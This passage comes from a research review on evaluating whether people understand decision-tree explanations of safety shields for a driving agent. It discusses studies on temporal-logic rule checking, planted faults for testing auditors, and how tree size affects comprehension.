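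Gyevnar and Towers still consider ratings useful for finding out which explanations people prefer and might adopt, and for comparing what people believe about their understanding with how well they do. They warn that someone with strong but incorrect beliefs about an agent may be more misled than someone who had no explanation. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups that saw a comparison. The corrected board got higher ratings than the high-contrast board for helping people see how their feedback had changed the agent, although it led to worse judgements across the 18 boards. Satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown the advantage of the high-contrast board. A confidence rating next to each answer is more useful, because researchers can compare it with whether the answer was right.

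### Asking about what the explanation leaves out

A person can read everything in an explanation correctly and still believe that it contains more than it does. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, an online study of 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of a program that estimates whether a person has a high or low risk of a disease. The program was a decision tree for about half of the participants and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, for the rest.

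Each participant saw four explanations, one at a time:

- the model itself, as a tree or an equation
- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall
- a map of how the result changes with two of the measurements
- a sentence giving a change in two measurements that would have led to a low-risk result.

Each explanation came with two statements, which participants had to mark as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". One was about something in the explanation, so it was true or false. The other was about something the explanation left out, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

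On the statements about what the explanation contained, participants were right 85 per cent of the time for the map, 68 per cent for the bar chart, 53 per cent for the sentence and 50 per cent for the model itself. On the statements about what it left out, they did best with the sentence, but only 39 per cent were right. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the correct answer for four. Those who got the statements about missing information wrong were also more confident than those who got them right, significantly so for the bar chart and the model itself.

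Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also easy to misread. Their comparison of four explanations fits this conclusion, but people may also choose "cannot infer" more often when they find an explanation difficult. That would lower their score on what the explanation contains and raise their score on what it leaves out, even if they understood its limits no better. Xuan and colleagues found little difference in how often more and less confident participants chose "cannot infer", but they do not report how often people chose it for each explanation, which is needed to test this possibility. Participants who understood more of the contents also did not do significantly worse on the omissions. The low scores on omissions are therefore firmer evidence than the supposed trade-off.

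Participants recognised the limits of an explanation somewhat less often when the model was a decision tree than when it was a logistic regression. They also tended to treat the measurement in a tree's first test as the most important one, but the order of the tests does not establish this. Readers of a shield's tree could easily make the same mistake.

For the car, the following questions all have the correct answer "cannot tell from the explanation":

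- With only the Level 1 tree: at 7 m, does the shield allow the car to keep its speed? The state is critical, so the shield blocks at least one action, but the tree does not identify it.
- With the Level 1 and Level 2 trees: at 7 m, will the car brake? The shield allows two actions, and the agent chooses between them.
- With the same trees: is keeping speed riskier at 6 m than at 9 m? Both distances lead to the same leaf.
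- With the execution tree for 4 m: is the risk of keeping speed above 0.2? The tree shows a probability of 0.175 and leaves out the rest.

The question about 6 m and 9 m needs careful wording. Most people will think the shorter distance is riskier, and they are probably right. A "yes" may therefore come from knowledge of driving rather than from misreading the tree. Some statements in the study by Xuan and colleagues have the same problem. One was that higher body mass index and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, which many people believe before they see any explanation. Asking "Can you tell from these trees whether …?" makes the task clearer.

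Researchers should also mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones and vary how many of each appear together. Xuan and colleagues asked exactly one of each about every explanation. A participant who noticed the pattern and was sure of one answer could have narrowed down the other, but participants rarely chose "cannot infer", which suggests that few did this.

### How questions go wrong, and how a pilot reveals it

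Some questions can be answered just by following lines on a chart. If the Level 2 tree is on the screen, "The obstacle is 7 m away; which actions does the shield allow?" is one such question, and so is the task that Qian and colleagues set. These questions fairly test whether an auditor can use the tree, but not whether anyone knows what the shield is for. In a small pilot study, researchers can replace the meaningful words with invented ones, so that the tree's test becomes "is the blick at least 5?" and the actions become "dax" and "wug". If people do just as well with the invented words, the question measures chart reading.

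People may be able to answer other questions with common sense alone. For example, they don't need a tree to know that a car 4 m from an obstacle shouldn't accelerate. Three actions can form eight sets, so ticking boxes at random gives the right set one time in eight. But anyone who can drive will assume that braking is the safest action and accelerating the riskiest, which leaves only three plausible sets and a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. A person who always ticks only "brake" is right at both 4 m and 2 m. The distances of 7 m and 12 m are more useful, because there the shield allows more actions than a cautious driver might expect.

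Researchers can find questions that don't require the explanation by running a pilot in which some people answer without seeing one. If 12 out of 15 of these people get a question right, the researchers should replace it, since the tree can hardly improve on that. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without an explanation in the study itself for the same reason, but by then it is too late to rewrite the questions. Participants can also get many answers right by relying on a simple assumption. In the control group of the study by Solomon and colleagues, 65 per cent of the updates improved the agent's average over the 18 boards, so a person who approved every such update without looking would have been right 65 per cent of the time.

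The wording can also give the answer away. "At 4 m, which is less than 5 m, may the car still keep its speed?" includes the relevant test and hints that the answer is no. People can also spot a correct option if it repeats a phrase from the tree, or is much longer and more careful than the others. To separate these clues from common sense, researchers can remove only the distance from the question. People should then do no better than chance, so if they still find the right option, they are getting it from the wording. Another check is to write a true and a false version of each statement and give them to different people. Xuan and colleagues did this in their main study, partly because some of their true statements contained a negative, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

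Sometimes the fault is in the answer key. In one study, participants read an explanation that a person with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 29 would have had a low-risk result. They then had to judge whether values of 160 and 35 would have left the result at high risk. The keyed answer was "true", but this follows only if the values in the explanation are the smallest change that produces a low-risk result. A careful reader who did not assume this would choose "cannot infer" and be marked wrong. Researchers can find such cases by asking a few colleagues to write the answer key independently and then discussing every disagreement.

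Colleagues and ordinary participants notice different things, so a pilot needs both. Xuan and colleagues first ran two rounds with 12 researchers from their own centre, to refine the wording and judge how many questions people could manage. The team dropped a planned comparison between a high-stakes medical scenario and a lower-stakes one because most of these researchers saw both as high-stakes. The team then ran two more rounds with 15 people from the recruitment platform used for the main study. For a shield, the most important pilot participants are people like the eventual users. The class name "safe" might confuse a safety driver but will not confuse an engineer who has worked with shields.

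## Testing whether people notice an unsafe rule

To answer a prediction question, a person only has to work out what the shield does in one state. An auditor who has to approve a shield must determine whether there is any situation the car can get into where the tree allows an action it should block. Finding one such situation is enough to show that the tree is unsafe, but the auditor has to rule out every one to show that it is safe.

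For the example car, checking four leaves is enough to tell whether the shield is safe. The possibilities multiply with more state values and steps. An agent that chooses among four moves at each of 30 steps has 4³⁰ possible sequences, which is more than a billion billion. Nobody can check these one by one, so a person has to reason about whole groups of cases or search for the one most likely to go wrong. Someone could therefore answer every prediction question correctly and still approve an unsafe shield.

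The nearest evidence on how well people do this comes from experiments with rules written in temporal logic.

### Safety rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change over time, and engineers use it to state what a shield must prevent. A safety rule for the car could be

always (distance > 0),

which means that the distance to the obstacle is above zero at every step from now on, so the car never hits it. Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shields from rules of this kind. The most common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds four expressions to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if".

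| Expression | Meaning in the logic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always x | x holds at every step from now on | The distance is always above zero |
| eventually x | x holds at least once, now or later | The car eventually reaches its parking space |
| next x | x holds at the next step | The car brakes at the next step |
| x until y | y holds at some point, and x holds at every step before that | The car brakes until it stands still |

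Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits, as in the rule "from second 0 to second 10, the speed is always below 25". Many researchers consider such rules easy to interpret because every part has a defined meaning that can be put into ordinary words.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined how well researchers had supported this belief. They searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the rules. Three of these cited social-science research in support, but none used it to design their method, and none asked anyone other than the authors to interpret the rules.

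Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults. They recruited volunteers from the general public through a participant pool at MIT and emailed research groups in formal methods, the mathematical study of whether systems meet their requirements. The researchers classed 13 participants as familiar with formal methods, after lowering some self-ratings that didn't match people's descriptions of their experience.

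Participants saw a grid set up for a game of capture the flag, together with an STL rule that limited how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who stood still and were absent from some grids. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The rule is valid, because blue wins with every plan that the rule allows.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
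- The rule is invalid, because it allows a plan with which blue loses.

Similarly, an auditor must judge whether all the choices a shield leaves the agent are acceptable.

After some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. The rule appeared as an STL formula, as indented English text, or as a decision tree whose tests were the conditions in the rule. Participants earned 5 dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performer received another 25 dollars.

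On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" without reading anything would expect to score 50 per cent, while one who chose among the three answers at random would expect 33 per cent. A mixture of these strategies could also produce the observed mean, since someone who answers "valid" 80 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two answers would expect to score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

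Some participants probably understood a good deal more than others. If all 62 had guessed in this way, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 9 points, less than half of what Siu and colleagues observed.

### Accepting bad rules with confidence

Participants' answers were mostly right for valid rules and mostly wrong for rules that allowed blue to lose. The differences between right and wrong answers were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations respectively. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor who checked a shield this way would approve unsafe trees.

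The three answer options may make the bias look larger than it is. A participant who sensed a problem with a losing rule but chose "no plan can satisfy it" seems to have been marked wrong, so some of the errors on unsafe rules could come from people who rejected the rule for the wrong reason.

Familiarity with formal methods and level of education were also significant factors in the main analysis. Participants' familiarity ratings correlated only weakly with their scores (0.28), and education had no significant correlation with score when Siu and colleagues examined it separately.

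Confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, differing by 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and not significantly less confident when they were wrong. This group is small, but it most resembles the people who would review a shield. A safety team shouldn't treat an expert's confidence as evidence that a tree is sound.

### What the results on format and complexity can show

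Format did not significantly affect accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English text, while some found the tree the easiest format and others found it the hardest. Unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem, because the text version replaced them all with words.

These results do not support the idea that people notice faults more easily when a rule is drawn as a tree, but they do not show that the three formats are equally good either. A non-significant difference may be zero or too small for the study to detect, and Siu and colleagues do not report the range of differences that would fit their data. Their trees also tested conditions over periods of time, such as whether a robot stays in an area from one step to the next. A shield's tree tests only the current state, which may be easier.

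The rules had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Neither measure had a significant effect on errors, although errors became slightly more common as complexity increased. Siu and colleagues suspect that stronger factors hid the effect. Their analysis also included both measures at once, so if longer rules were usually more deeply nested, each measure could have masked the other's effect.

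A test such as "d < 5" has three symbols, so the 40 tests in the largest Level 2 tree for the two-lane highway have roughly 120 symbols. The experiment covered too narrow a range of sizes to show whether people cope with a tree that large as well as with a small one.

### Asking people to work out examples

In the follow-up paper *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu (2024), tested whether people judge rules better if they have to work out examples first. Participants saw a map on which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary opponent. They judged ten rules as valid or invalid. The rules had 43 to 97 symbols and used English words such as "always" and "eventually".

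A control group only had to say whether a rule was valid, while two other groups had to draw routes first. These two groups needed three routes that obeyed the rule and won to call it valid, or one route that obeyed the rule and lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the rule. The other group received no such feedback, and 34 per cent of its routes broke the rule.

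| Group | Participants | Gave up | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The accuracy and time figures exclude the eight people who gave up. Hurley and colleagues identified them afterwards by their very short times or meaningless routes. Another four participants thought aloud while they worked and were not part of the comparison. A study of shields should report how many people give up, because auditors may also give up.

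Drawing routes roughly doubled the time but did not significantly improve accuracy. However, each group had only about 15 people, and with a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference between two groups is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way. The data fit a real gain of 10 points about as well as no gain.

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, while random guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent. The 45 per cent in the earlier experiment is not directly comparable, because participants had more answers to choose from. Hurley and colleagues consider the new result better than chance but too low for most practical uses.

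The routes help explain why the examples had so little effect. People who accepted an unsafe rule were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to find winning routes, but finding three of them doesn't show that the rule prevents every loss. One participant described a more promising method, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and see whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software show them routes that only just satisfy the rule.

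This time, people did not judge valid rules significantly more accurately than invalid ones. One possible reason is that participants no longer had to choose between two kinds of invalid rule. Another is that those who drew routes needed only one route to reject a rule but three to accept it, so rejecting could be less work. The bias towards accepting rules may therefore depend on the design of the task. Confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups.

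### How trained people misread rules

Some people approve a bad rule because they misunderstand what it says. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly. Neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed, although some of them knew LTL. Over two years, the team surveyed 158 students on a university logic course and 29 researchers. They used the first survey to develop the questions and the later ones to measure errors.

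Participants translated formulas into English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula. In the later surveys, researchers made mistakes in 15 per cent of their translations into English and students in 23 to 24 per cent. When writing formulas, researchers made mistakes in 28 per cent and students in 47 per cent. Several misconceptions recurred, and the examples in the last column apply them to the car.

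| Misconception | Formula | How a reader may misunderstand it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an "always" that isn't there | distance > 0 | The car never crashes. In fact, the formula covers only the current step. |
| Thinking that "until" doesn't guarantee an ending | brake until standstill | The car may brake forever without stopping. In fact, it must stop at some point. |
| Thinking that "until" ends the earlier condition | brake until standstill | The car must release the brake when it stops. In fact, it may keep braking. |
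| Applying a condition at the wrong step | always (if distance < 5, brake) | The car brakes one step after coming closer than 5 m. In fact, it must brake at once. |
| Thinking that "eventually" means the first occasion | eventually (accelerate, and from the next step on never accelerate) | The car accelerates exactly once. In fact, it may do so several times before the last. |

In the translation task, half of the students in the second survey and 9 of the 11 in the fourth made the mistake about whether "until" guarantees an ending. Everyday English makes the word harder to interpret. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with one whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. The logic doesn't require the second robot's motor to switch off on arrival, but people naturally assume that it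 will.

Only some of these mistakes would lead someone to approve an unsafe rule. Overlooking a missing "always" is particularly dangerous, because the reader believes the formula forbids all crashes when it permits one at the second step. Readers can't make this mistake with a shield's tree, which contains no temporal expressions, but someone can make it earlier, when writing or checking the rule from which software computes the shield. If that rule lacks the "always", the tree can match the shield perfectly and still be unsafe.

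Specialists make such mistakes too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed researchers connected with a symposium on a version of LTL for sequences that end. They were wrong in 8 per cent of their answers about whether a single sequence fitted a formula, 20 per cent of their descriptions of formulas and 34 per cent of the formulas they wrote. These figures suggest that judging one case may be easier than grasping everything a rule allows, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

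Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the single-sequence answers from the 2022 surveys. Participants in those surveys did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they too had more trouble when the correct answer was negative. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except mismatches in one of the surveys.

Some recent methods ask people to judge example sequences instead of a whole rule. Prasad and colleagues' software starts with several candidate rules and finds sequences that some of them allow and others forbid. A person says whether each sequence is acceptable, and the software discards candidates that conflict with the answers. In tasks that started with 3 to 9 candidates, people with almost no knowledge of LTL made a median of 8 to 13 judgements per task. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes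 a similar method that also lets users answer questions in ordinary language.

A developer could use the same approach to check a shield by judging single situations that the software selects. This would be a good way to find faults, but it wouldn't test whether the developer understood the tree. It would also depend on the candidates, because if none of them takes ice into account, the software has no basis for selecting an icy road.

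### Planting faults in a shield's trees

To test whether people notice unsafe trees, researchers need trees with known faults. They can copy the correct trees for a shield and add one fault to each copy. For the example car, with a safety threshold of 0.05, suitable faults include the following.

| Planted fault | What the shield in the faulty tree allows | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Move the Level 2 boundary from 5 m to 4 m | Keeping speed at 4 m | 0.30 |
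| Add "accelerate" to the Level 2 leaf for 5 m and above | Accelerating at 7 m | 0.40 |
| Move the Level 1 boundary from 10 m to 7 m, so that 7 m counts as safe | Accelerating at 7 m | 0.40 |
| Keep the correct trees, but let the car drive on ice | Keeping speed at 7 m on ice | 0.15 |

Some changes look like faults but don't affect safety. If the software records distance in whole metres, moving a boundary from 5 m to 4.5 m changes nothing. Moving the Level 1 boundary from 3 m to 2 m reclassifies the state at 2 m from dangerous to critical, but the Level 2 tree still allows only braking there. Researchers should therefore use software to compare each altered tree with the computed risks in every state before writing the answer key.

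Random changes also tend to produce faults that are too easy to spot. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues faced a similar problem when generating wrong answers for students in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), and based the answers on known misconceptions instead. No one has published a list of misconceptions about shield trees, but a pilot study could start one. For example, if several people confuse the yes and no branches of a test, a tree with two branches swapped would make a good planted fault.

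A fault can also be so obvious that people spot it by common sense, as with a tree that lets a car accelerate 4 m from an obstacle. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter and colleagues in which trained computer scientists resorted to informal reasoning when formal rules referred to real things. Faults at distances where the right action isn't obvious better test whether people have worked through the tree.

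Participants also need information about the car, because the tree alone doesn't show whether 5 m is the right boundary. Researchers could tell them how far the car travels in one step, how well it brakes and how much risk the user accepts. A full table of risks would help too much, because participants would only have to compare it with the leaves. The icy road belongs in a separate set of questions, because the fault there is in the world model, not the tree.

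Researchers can ask participants, "Is there any situation in which this tree allows an action that it should block?" Anyone who answers yes should then name a situation and the action. Software can check this answer, which separates people who found the fault from those who rejected the tree for a wrong reason. There is no equally short proof that a tree is sound, as the winning routes in the study by Hurley and colleagues showed. Trees that are only too strict need a separate question, because blocking a harmless action is a different problem from allowing a dangerous one.

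Half of the trees should be faulty, so that anyone who accepts or rejects every tree scores 50 per cent. Each participant should see only one version of a tree, sound or faulty, since comparing the two would reveal the change. If different people judge the two versions, researchers can be sure that the sound trees aren't simply shorter or easier to read.

Researchers should record two kinds of mistake separately. A *false acceptance* is approving a faulty tree, and a *false alarm* is rejecting a sound one. Both concern the whole tree, whereas false permissions and false blocks concern one action in one state. The next table shows why a single accuracy score isn't enough. In it, three imaginary participants each judge ten faulty and ten sound trees, and the last two columns apply their error rates to 1,000 real trees, 50 of which are faulty.

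| Participant | False acceptances out of 10 | False alarms out of 10 | Accuracy | Faulty trees approved out of 50 | Sound trees rejected out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 70% | 20 | 190 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 70% | 5 | 475 |
| Cleo, who accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 50% | 50 | 0 |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate, but Ana would approve four times as many faulty trees. Cleo would judge 95 per cent of the 1,000 real trees correctly without looking at any of them. The calculation assumes that people behave the same way when faults are rare, but they may not. Siu and colleagues point out that their participants had no sense of how often rules were valid, whereas users of a real system usually have some expectation.

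Payment can affect whether participants are more likely to approve an unsafe rule or reject a valid one. In the capture-the-flag experiment, either mistake cost participants the same amount. An auditor who approves an unsafe shield has much more to lose, and so may reject more trees than a paid volunteer would. Researchers could deduct more for approving an unsafe rule, but they should do so in every group and report the amounts.

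Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people several rules and asking which one is valid, so that they can't just accept whatever they see. With shields, this would mean putting a sound tree next to a faulty one. This would be a useful test for a developer choosing between two versions, but an auditor usually receives a single tree. For auditors, researchers could instead ask half the participants to imagine that the car is trying to crash, and see whether that half approves fewer faulty trees without rejecting more sound ones.

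## Choosing how large a tree to show, and what size says about understanding

Every prediction question and every planted fault needs a tree, and the same shield can have exact trees of very different sizes. Researchers therefore have to choose a size before they can test anything else. The choice is also relevant to how far Rieder and colleagues' node counts are evidence of comprehension.

### The case for counting nodes

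Counting nodes takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time. Two teams can compare their trees without recruiting participants. A learning program can also use the count to search for simpler trees, which it couldn't do if every step required a human experiment. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) lists tree depth among the measures of explainability that don't require human participants. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) uses the average number of tests on the way to an answer and treats it as a good indicator of comprehensibility.

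At the extremes, size is a good guide to how easy an explanation is to read. Reading the largest lookup table of Rieder and colleagues at one entry per second would take more than 64 hours without a break. The 57-node Level 1 tree for the same shield is easier to read, and we don't need an experiment to show that.

Even among trees that people can read, such as one with 20 nodes and one with 60, size could still be a poor guide to how well people understand them. In 2000, Pazzani wrote that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) still quoted him to support their own doubts in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, although several experiments had tested the idea by then.

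### An experiment with trees about animals

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 69 data-mining researchers, students and other computer specialists in Slovenia and Croatia. The trees in the study sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, using tests such as whether the animal produces milk. Piltaver and colleagues chose animals because everyone knows something about them. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and 4 to 20 nodes, and some tests had three or four possible answers instead of two.

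The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of answers per test and the *question depth*, which is the length of the path to the deepest leaf needed to answer a question. One tree can produce both easy and hard questions. In their basic seven-leaf tree, for example, it takes one test to reach the mammal leaf and five to reach the mollusc leaf.

| Task | What participants did | Questions | Participants | Correct answers |
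|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Used the tree to find an animal's class | 30 | 69 | 97.6% |
| Explain | Chose which properties would have to change, or stay the same, for the tree to give another class | 18 | 52 | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement about a class | 23 | 52 | 96.0% |
| Discover | Found a property that is unusual for a class, such as not flying for a bird | 8 | 52 | 72.8% |

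For a shield, the first task corresponds to looking up which actions are allowed in a state, and the second to finding out what would unblock an action. The other two are closer to an auditor's work because they require reading more of the tree. Participants also rated 11 trees and compared eight pairs.

Path length had the most consistent effect. When the researchers increased it and kept the tree's other properties fixed, classification took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and participants rated it as significantly harder in 16 of 18. More leaves also made people slower, but only when the question was not trivial. If one test shows that an animal is a mammal, a person can ignore the rest of the tree, however many leaves it has. In the validate and discover tasks, the number of leaves had an effect closer to that of path length.

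These results concern time and perceived difficulty much more than mistakes. Longer paths did not affect accuracy in the classify task, where almost everyone was right, and the decline in accuracy in the other tasks was not statistically significant. Reading five tests naturally takes longer than reading one, and taking longer does not mean that someone failed to understand. Part of the extra time in the explain task also came from having to make one selection for each test on the path. In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, a report on a pilot with 18 people, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues estimate that each selection took 1 to 2.5 seconds.

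The number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings of whole trees, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes and 0.57 for the depth of the tree. The gap between leaves and nodes doesn't matter for shields, because it can only arise when some tests have more than two answers.

A correlation of 0.97 is good evidence that size matters, but it comes from people's opinions about 11 small trees. The pilot showed that people's opinions can differ from their performance. In its discover task, questions that people rated as harder tended to have more correct answers, partly because some participants misunderstood the task, found the questions easy and got almost all of them wrong.

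The paired comparisons covered the trees' appearance as well as their size. Participants answered on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the two trees were equally comprehensible.

| Comparison | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Drawn tree over plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves over 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names over meaningless ones | 1.54 |
| Short branches on the left over a random layout | 0.56 |

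Almost half of the participants saw no difference between the two layouts, and 42 per cent preferred the ordered one. These figures come from a single opinion question, so they are only weak evidence that layout matters. The preference for meaningful names was nearly as strong as the preference for the tree with six fewer leaves. A study of tree size must therefore keep the names and the drawing style constant, or their effects could be mistaken for effects of size.

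### Measures that include path length

Piltaver and colleagues propose two measures that combine the number of leaves with the length of the paths to them:

c₁ = Σ wₗ dₗ

c₂ = Σ wₗ (Σ bᵢ)

In both formulas, the outer sum runs over all the leaves. For a leaf l, dₗ is the number of tests on the path from the root, and wₗ is a weight for how much the leaf matters. The inner sum in c₂ runs over the tests on that path, and bᵢ is the number of possible answers to test i.

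With equal weights, c₁ correlated with the ratings at 0.74 and c₂ at 0.90, both worse than counting leaves. But the ratings were a hard test for the formulas, because participants judged each tree as a whole and the formulas are meant to reflect the effort of reaching particular leaves. Every test in a shield's tree has two answers, so c₂ is exactly twice c₁ and the choice between them makes no difference.

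The weights matter more. If each leaf's weight is the share of states that end there, c₁ becomes the average number of tests per state, the measure Schaaf and colleagues use. The next table gives this average for two exact trees for the example car. The first is the tree shown earlier, which tests 10 m, then 5 m, then 3 m. The second tests 5 m first, then either 10 m or 3 m. The calculation assumes the car is at least 10 m from the obstacle in 80 per cent of states, between 5 and 10 m in 10 per cent, between 3 and 5 m in 6 per cent, and closer than 3 m in 4 per cent.

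| Tree | Nodes | c₁ with equal weights | Average tests per state | Tests needed at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m first | 7 | 9 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 5 m first | 7 | 8 | 2.0 | 2 |

These trees have the same number of nodes. The average path is shorter in the tree that starts with 10 m, because the car is usually far from the obstacle, but a driver who is 2 m away gets an answer sooner from the other tree. Weighting paths by frequency can therefore give a better score to a tree that puts the safe states near the root and the dangerous ones at the bottom. Piltaver and colleagues also allow for weights that reflect the importance of a class. A safety team could use these to favour short paths to critical and dangerous states, but would have to justify the weights it chose.

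### Results that seem to point the other way

A small tree may not be the easiest way to present a rule. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three formats. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. The students classified cases, checked statements and decided whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence.

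The results favoured decision tables in which every case matches exactly one row. Such a table is much shorter than a shield's lookup table. For the example car, it would need four rows, one for each leaf of the car's tree, and researchers could test it alongside the tree.

In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of trees and sets of rules. Piltaver and colleagues report that the students found trees easier to understand than rules, and that models became harder to understand as they grew more complex. In the pilot report, the same team cites the study as evidence that measures based only on complexity are too simple. These two readings are compatible, because complexity can be related to understanding across many models even if some small models are hard to follow.

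Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, found that people could understand a larger explanation better than a smaller one. They showed a 31-node tree and a much shorter rule list to 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Both imitated a program that predicts diabetes risk. The students answered five questions about each and were significantly more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02).

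A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. A reader interpreting the fifth rule has to remember that the first four did not apply. On a question about which lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 65 per cent of people answered correctly, compared with 91 per cent on the corresponding question about the tree.

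The format and content changed along with the size, so this does not show that a large tree is easier than a small one. It does suggest that the shape of a shield's tree deserves attention. The car's tree that starts with 10 m works much like a rule list, since every "no" leads to another test. Someone who reads "at least 5 m: brake, keep speed" has to remember that the distance is also below 10 m.

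Bastani and colleagues also tested explanations of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, a standard reinforcement learning problem. They compared a 15-node tree with a smaller set of rules. Two of the three questions were about the controller's overall behaviour, such as whether its action depended on the cart's position when it shouldn't. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the tree and the rules. This part of the experiment is closer to testing explanations of a shield, but three questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

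Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which of two if-then rules they found more plausible, instead of testing what they could do with the rules. Their 390 participants made nearly 3,000 judgements about pairs of rules learned from data on mushrooms, traffic accidents, cities and films. Usually one rule in a pair was longer. Participants showed no overall preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they preferred longer ones. The instructions told them they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct.

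Fürnkranz and colleagues call an explanation plausible if a person is likely to accept it. They define comprehensibility by how few mistakes a person makes when applying a model to new cases. Their example of a comprehensible but implausible rule is that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this rule, but it does not fit what people know about the weather.

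Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from their different measures. A longer rule can be more convincing and still take more time to apply. Every path in a shield's tree is also an if-then rule, so an auditor might accept a long path because it looks thorough. The studies also changed different things. Piltaver and colleagues varied the size of trees while keeping the subject and drawing style the same, whereas Bastani and colleagues compared a tree with a different kind of explanation. The Piltaver experiment, which used trees about animals, is therefore better evidence for the effect of size alone, although its largest tree had only 20 nodes.

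### Familiar tests and difficult calculations

In *TREPAN Reloaded*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019) used a program called TREPAN to build decision trees that imitate neural networks trained to make predictions about loans and heart disease. They modified the program to prefer tests on general concepts, which they expected people to know better than specialised ones. The modified program takes these concepts from an ontology, a formal description of a subject that arranges its concepts from general to specific.

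The program gives each concept a value called its information content,

IC = 1 − log(number of more specific concepts, including itself) / log(number of all concepts).

A very general concept has an information content (IC) near 0, and a very specific one has an IC near 1. The program multiplies a test's usual score, which reflects how well the test separates the cases, by 1 − IC. In the paper's loan example, the concept "loan applicant" has an IC of 0.73, so a test on it keeps 27 per cent of its score.

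Each of the experiment's 63 participants saw six trees about one of the two subjects. In one task, they classified a complete case. In the other, they received only some of the details and judged a statement, such as one about whether education affects a man's eligibility for a loan.

| Task | Correct, ordinary trees | Correct, trees with general concepts | Mean time, ordinary trees | Mean time, trees with general concepts |
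|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 36 s | 27 s |

The trees with general concepts were also slightly less complex, but Confalonieri and colleagues still found the improvement after accounting for complexity. The evidence is also limited because the study used only 12 trees and its participants were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, 28 of them with a doctorate.

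The same experiment provides the clearest evidence that larger trees lead to more mistakes. Confalonieri and colleagues built on the results of Piltaver and colleagues to predict difficulty from a tree's structure:

U = α × n/5 + (1 − α) × b/25.

Here n is the number of leaves, b is the number of branches along the paths to all the leaves, and α sets the balance between the two. Trees that were more complex by this measure led to significantly less accurate answers (p = 0.0005) and longer response times. The effect on response time was strongest when people had to judge a statement, which often requires following several paths.

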